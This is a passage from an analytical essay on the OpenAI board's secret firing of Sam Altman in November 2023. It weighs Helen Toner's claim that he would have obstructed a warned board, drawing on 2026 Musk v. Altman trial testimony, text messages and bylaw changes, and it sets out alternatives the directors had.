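Altman himself responded on the day the Economist reply appeared, speaking by video link to a United Nations conference on AI in Geneva. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, asked him about Toner's criticisms. Altman said he disagreed with her "recollection of events" but that she "genuinely cares about a good AGI outcome", and declined to give a "line-by-line refutation", according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit*.

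This is the closest Altman has come to contradicting the claim that he would "pull out all the stops", but only loosely. He disputed Toner's recollection of events, while the claim is a prediction of what he would have done if warned, which he never was. He may have meant that her whole account was wrong, including her opinion of him, but he did not identify any statement he disputed.

Altman had been a little more forthcoming in March 2024, when the review ended. Techlife News quoted him as admitting that he could have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care". He was probably referring to his attempt to get Toner off the board after she published her paper. If so, he was admitting that he had treated her badly, but not that he had lied to the other directors about her.

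At the trial, on 12 May 2026, Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He spoke of "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and denied having created a "toxic culture of lying". ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that he also criticised how the board had handled his removal.

Altman's denial that he intended to mislead responded to the old board's public reason for firing him, but Toner's complaint was broader. In testimony that Fortune (2026) quoted, she said the "pattern of behavior" behind the firing involved both his honesty and "his resistance of board oversight". His denial does not address that resistance, which matters more to the prediction because a chief executive could resist his directors without lying to them.

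Farrow, who spoke to Altman many times over 18 months, reported a more reflective answer. Altman attributed the complaints about his honesty to a wish to please people and an aversion to conflict, and said he had at least partly outgrown these tendencies. His answer could support or weaken Toner's claim, since someone who avoids conflict might be less likely to fight his board openly but more likely to lobby its members privately, one at a time.

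Nobody seems to have asked Altman publicly what he would have done if someone had warned him. Thompson apparently did not, and press reports of Altman's and Taylor's testimony mention no such question. The omission is understandable in court, because the other side would probably have objected that the question called for speculation, and Musk's lawyers were more interested in lies that Altman might actually have told. An answer would have had limited value anyway, since Altman was unlikely to say that he would have sabotaged the board.

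### Microsoft's complaint

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, criticized the secrecy more directly than anyone at OpenAI did. He testified on 11 May 2026 that a director should have contacted him before the firing, because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". Courthouse News reported that he called the episode "amateur city, as far as I was concerned".

Nadella's testimony bears on the case for secrecy but does not contradict Toner's prediction. He did not say that Altman would have accepted a warning calmly, or that he would have kept a warning secret himself. Within days he was offering Altman a job, so the directors had some reason to doubt that Nadella would have stayed neutral. He was also testifying for a defendant in the lawsuit, and had good reason to present Microsoft as uninvolved in OpenAI's decisions. But his complaint holds even if the directors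 were right about Altman, because they could have called Nadella on Thursday night, once they had signed the papers.

Nadella also complained that when he asked the directors why they had fired Altman, they "never gave me a specific answer", according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was 'amateur city'* (2026). He agreed in court that a lack of candour would be grounds for firing a chief executive, so he might have listened to a detailed case. Without one, he suspected that "jealousies" had played a part.

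Toner's reason for secrecy cannot explain this, because the directors had already fired Altman when Nadella asked his questions. They may have been following legal advice, or protecting the executives who had confided in them. Toner said on the podcast that people at OpenAI who had criticised Altman were afraid of what he would do to them if he came back.

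## Whether the prediction was right and whether it justified secrecy

Altman's behaviour in the days after the firing tests Toner's prediction only indirectly, but messages from Musk v. Altman now make it easier to separate what he did himself from what employees, investors and Microsoft did on his behalf.

### What Altman did from 17 to 21 November 2023

On the Friday, people other than Altman took most of the initiative. Brockman resigned, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, and a handful of other researchers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to declare their loyalty and say they would resign, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from the case. Scott's account has the employees approaching Altman, though Scott may have heard this from Altman's side.

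At 7:42 on Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman to ask if he was free. Altman replied that he was on a board call, presumably with the directors who had just fired him. Nadella asked him to call afterward and wrote, "I have one idea." That evening Nadella forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, whose staff had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary that could "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman answered "kk". Microsoft put the cost of taking on OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion. The published messages do not show Altman asking for any of this, but the subsidiary gave him a place to go and bring his colleagues.

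Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday Altman and Brockman were at OpenAI's offices, meeting executives who wanted them back, while angry investors pressed the directors to give way. From early that evening until Monday morning, Altman and Murati exchanged 78 texts. According to Field, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree to a "configuration", but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work and that they needed to prepare "plan b". He asked Murati whether D'Angelo knew she had rehired him, and she said yes. He also asked whether it was time to send the directors the employees' letter.

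More than 750 people eventually signed that letter, and Murati's name came first. They threatened to leave for the Microsoft subsidiary unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. They suggested new directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", both of whom Altman had already favoured. His question to Murati shows that he knew about the letter before the directors received it and had some say in its timing, but not that he wrote it or collected the signatures.

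The same texts contain the best evidence against Toner's prediction. Altman asked Murati what would improve matters and said he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". He did not walk away, and he may have hoped Murati would pass the offer on, but "still" suggests he had made it before. He also asked why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". If they had, some of what looks like a campaign against them was a negotiation they were taking part in.

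The directors did not take him back that night. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Nadella later testified that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that seeing them all join a competitor would have been worse.

On Tuesday Altman consulted Nadella, Scott and Smith about who should sit on a new board. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman then proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not as a director. Smith thought it too risky to leave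 Altman's future to Summers, whom he called "so mercurial". Altman said he would accept it: "it's bullshit but i want to save this".

Altman had insisted that the old board go, and he largely got his way. In return he gave up his own seat, accepted a director who had voted to fire him, and agreed to an investigation overseen by people he did not fully control. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #12*, wrote that Altman had been willing to "burn down OpenAI". The messages support the weaker claim that he was prepared to leave with much of the staff, and that he used that prospect while bargaining for a deal that would make leaving unnecessary.

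### Whether he would have done the same with a warning

*An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* overstates the case when it says, "Events proved that the board were justified in their belief." The same post points out that people normally resist attempts to fire them, and that a chief executive can do so in acceptable ways. If an honest chief executive and an unscrupulous one would both have called their largest investor and negotiated a return, we can infer little about which kind Altman was from the fact that he did so.

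The surprise also contributed to the backlash. Employees complained about "the process" by which the directors removed Altman, and said the directors had never backed their allegations with written evidence despite many requests. A week's notice would have given Altman more time to organise, but it would also have removed some of the reasons his staff were angry.

His conduct that weekend is much better evidence of his means. Many employees were loyal to him, and Nadella was ready to help him within a day. Microsoft could also have withheld the computing power that OpenAI's products ran on, which Fortune called its "even bigger trump card". Brockman, as chairman, would normally have decided when the board met. Altman had all these advantages before the firing too, and a warning would have let him use them while the directors were still deciding.

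The better evidence that Altman was willing to use such means against the board comes from before the firing. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published an account in 2025 based on dozens of interviews. According to Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Hagey reported that Murati had told Toner that Altman insisted for weeks on bringing someone from human resources to his one-to-one meetings with Murati, until Murati promised not to share certain information with the board.

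If this is accurate, Altman pressured an executive to keep information from his directors, which is close to what Toner predicted. But this is Murati's account, and a manager in conflict with a colleague may have a legitimate reason to want a witness.

Toner's prediction is close to certain if it means that Altman would have lobbied hard to keep his job. The story and his canvassing against Toner also make it plausible that he would have misled or intimidated people to stop the vote, which is the harsher reading of her prediction.

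### How one vote could have stopped the removal

The bylaws, dated January 2016, required a majority to add or remove directors, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Altman and Brockman would therefore have needed two of the other four directors to remove anyone or appoint an ally, but only one to save Altman's job.

Sutskever was the obvious person for Altman to approach. He worked with Altman every day and had recently supported asking Toner to leave. By Hagey's account, the others told him they had worried that he was a spy testing their loyalty to Altman. On Monday 20 November, three days after the firing, Sutskever wrote publicly, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", and he signed the employees' letter.

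Sutskever changed his mind too late to reverse the decision by himself. Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, only four directors remained, and the three independent directors were a majority without him. If he had changed his mind on Thursday, he would have prevented the removal. This is the strongest point in favour of secrecy, since it shows that the directors' margin was as thin as they feared and that one of them could waver.

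Sutskever's reasons for changing his mind matter, though. He testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity. He also described a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive unless Altman returned, and that letting the company fail would be inconsistent with its mission. As he remembered it, Toner replied that letting it fail would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but at the time his answer was "definitely 'No'".

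Before the firing, Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly about it. If Altman had found out in time, he could have correctly told Sutskever that much of the staff would leave. A director who changes his vote after learning something true and important has not been sabotaged, though Toner might have said Altman was undermining the board. Secrecy protected the majority partly by keeping the directors from learning a fact they needed to know.

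OpenAI has since changed its bylaws to require a vote of two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors to fire the chief executive. The change was adopted in October 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), which cites an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. The threshold is higher, but employees no longer count towards it, so if the rule had applied in 2023, the three independent directors could have removed Altman without Sutskever.

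### The case for secrecy, step by step

The argument for telling almost no one has five premises: the directors had the right to remove Altman; if he had known, he would have obstructed them by unfair means; he would probably have succeeded; anyone they told might have alerted him; and a failed attempt would have been worse than a removal nobody was ready for.

The argument is sound on the directors' authority, as WilmerHale accepted. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) raised a different legal doubt, about whether directors may serve the interests of "all of humanity" to the exclusion of those of investors and employees. That doubt is relevant to Toner's reported readiness to let the company collapse, but not to whether the directors had to warn Altman.

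The margin was narrow, so it is reasonable to fear that he would have succeeded. It is plausible but unproven that he would have used unfair means, and the argument for secrecy depends on this more than Toner's account suggests. If Altman would only have defended himself vigorously, the directors were using secrecy to protect their decision from a defense he was arguably entitled to make.

The danger of a leak was greatest while the directors were deliberating and fell sharply once they had signed. They told Murati on Thursday night, and no published evidence suggests that she warned Altman before noon on Friday. This is only one case, but it shows that an executive close to him could keep the secret that long.

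The argument is weakest where it compares the harms of secrecy with those of warning Altman. The directors won the vote but lost control of the company within days. Fortune (2023) reported that governance experts thought the directors had presided over "chaos rather than an orderly transition". Altman returned without a board seat and faced an inquiry, so the directors did achieve something, but secrecy did not achieve their aim of replacing him.

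Secrecy also left the directors' evidence largely unchecked. Sutskever, who thought the process was rushed, testified that he had believed he knew whether Altman supported a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but realised in hindsight that he had not known. Even if hearing from Altman and Brockman would not have changed the outcome, the directors would have learned which of their allegations the two men could rebut.

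### What the directors could have done instead

A confidential inquiry would have been the best way to check the second-hand evidence. Outside lawyers could have begun with documents, such as the safety board's records on GPT-4 Turbo, before speaking to anyone. D'Angelo, a director, had already brought out important information by asking an ordinary question about the Startup Fund. A full inquiry would have been much riskier. WilmerHale's later took about three months and dozens of interviews, and it is hard to believe that Altman would have heard nothing in that time. The directors could reasonably have rejected an inquiry on that scale, but this does not explain why they could not check a few of the most serious allegations against documents.

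The directors could also have heard Altman just before voting. He joined their call at noon on Friday anyway, so they could have put the main allegations to him and listened to his response for an hour. He would have had little time to rally staff or investors. The main risk was that he would win over Sutskever on the call. If he could do that in an hour, the majority was too weak to lead the company through what followed. An hour's hearing could not have settled the disputed facts, but it would have given the directors a better answer to the complaint that they had acted unfairly.

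The directors most needed a successor willing to defend the decision. Murati had less than 24 hours to prepare. The directors were counting on her support, according to Zvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, but when they asked her to take over they did not tell her why they had fired Altman. They had told her by Sunday night, since she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons", but by then she was working for his return.

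Toner blamed Murati for much of this. In testimony that Field quoted, Toner called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and said she had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising "that she was the wind". Murati had apparently told the directors that she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati herself was pivotal to legitimising it, since her complaints had helped bring it about.

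Toner has a point, but the directors could have asked Murati a few days earlier whether she would explain the firing to the staff in person. She might have refused or told Altman, and either would have endangered the plan. Yet they were about to put her in charge of the company. If they could not trust her with the reasons, they needed another candidate, and they recruited Shear over a single weekend. He might not have fared better at the start, since the employees' letter objected to his replacing Murati.

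Telling Microsoft would have been the least dangerous of these options, provided the directors had already signed. According to GeekWire's account of the court filings, Murati did call Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman, earlier than some press reports suggested. Scott wrote that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck". If a director with a prepared explanation had called on Thursday night, Nadella would have had time to ask questions and reassure customers.

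Telling Nadella the night before would also have given him time to help Altman. Microsoft needed little more than a day to prepare a subsidiary for Altman, and Nadella might have used the night to press one of the four directors to withdraw. But Nadella said he preferred to keep OpenAI intact, and the directors could have asked him to support Murati before he had committed to anyone. Calling him early on Friday morning would have kept most of that benefit and left less time for a leak.

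None of these options would have required the directors to stay silent after the announcement. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting, recounts a meeting at which Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, or the executives would quit. Zvi thinks the directors said so little largely to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence. By then Altman knew everything the secrecy had been meant to keep from him, and the directors needed the support of the people still waiting for an explanation.
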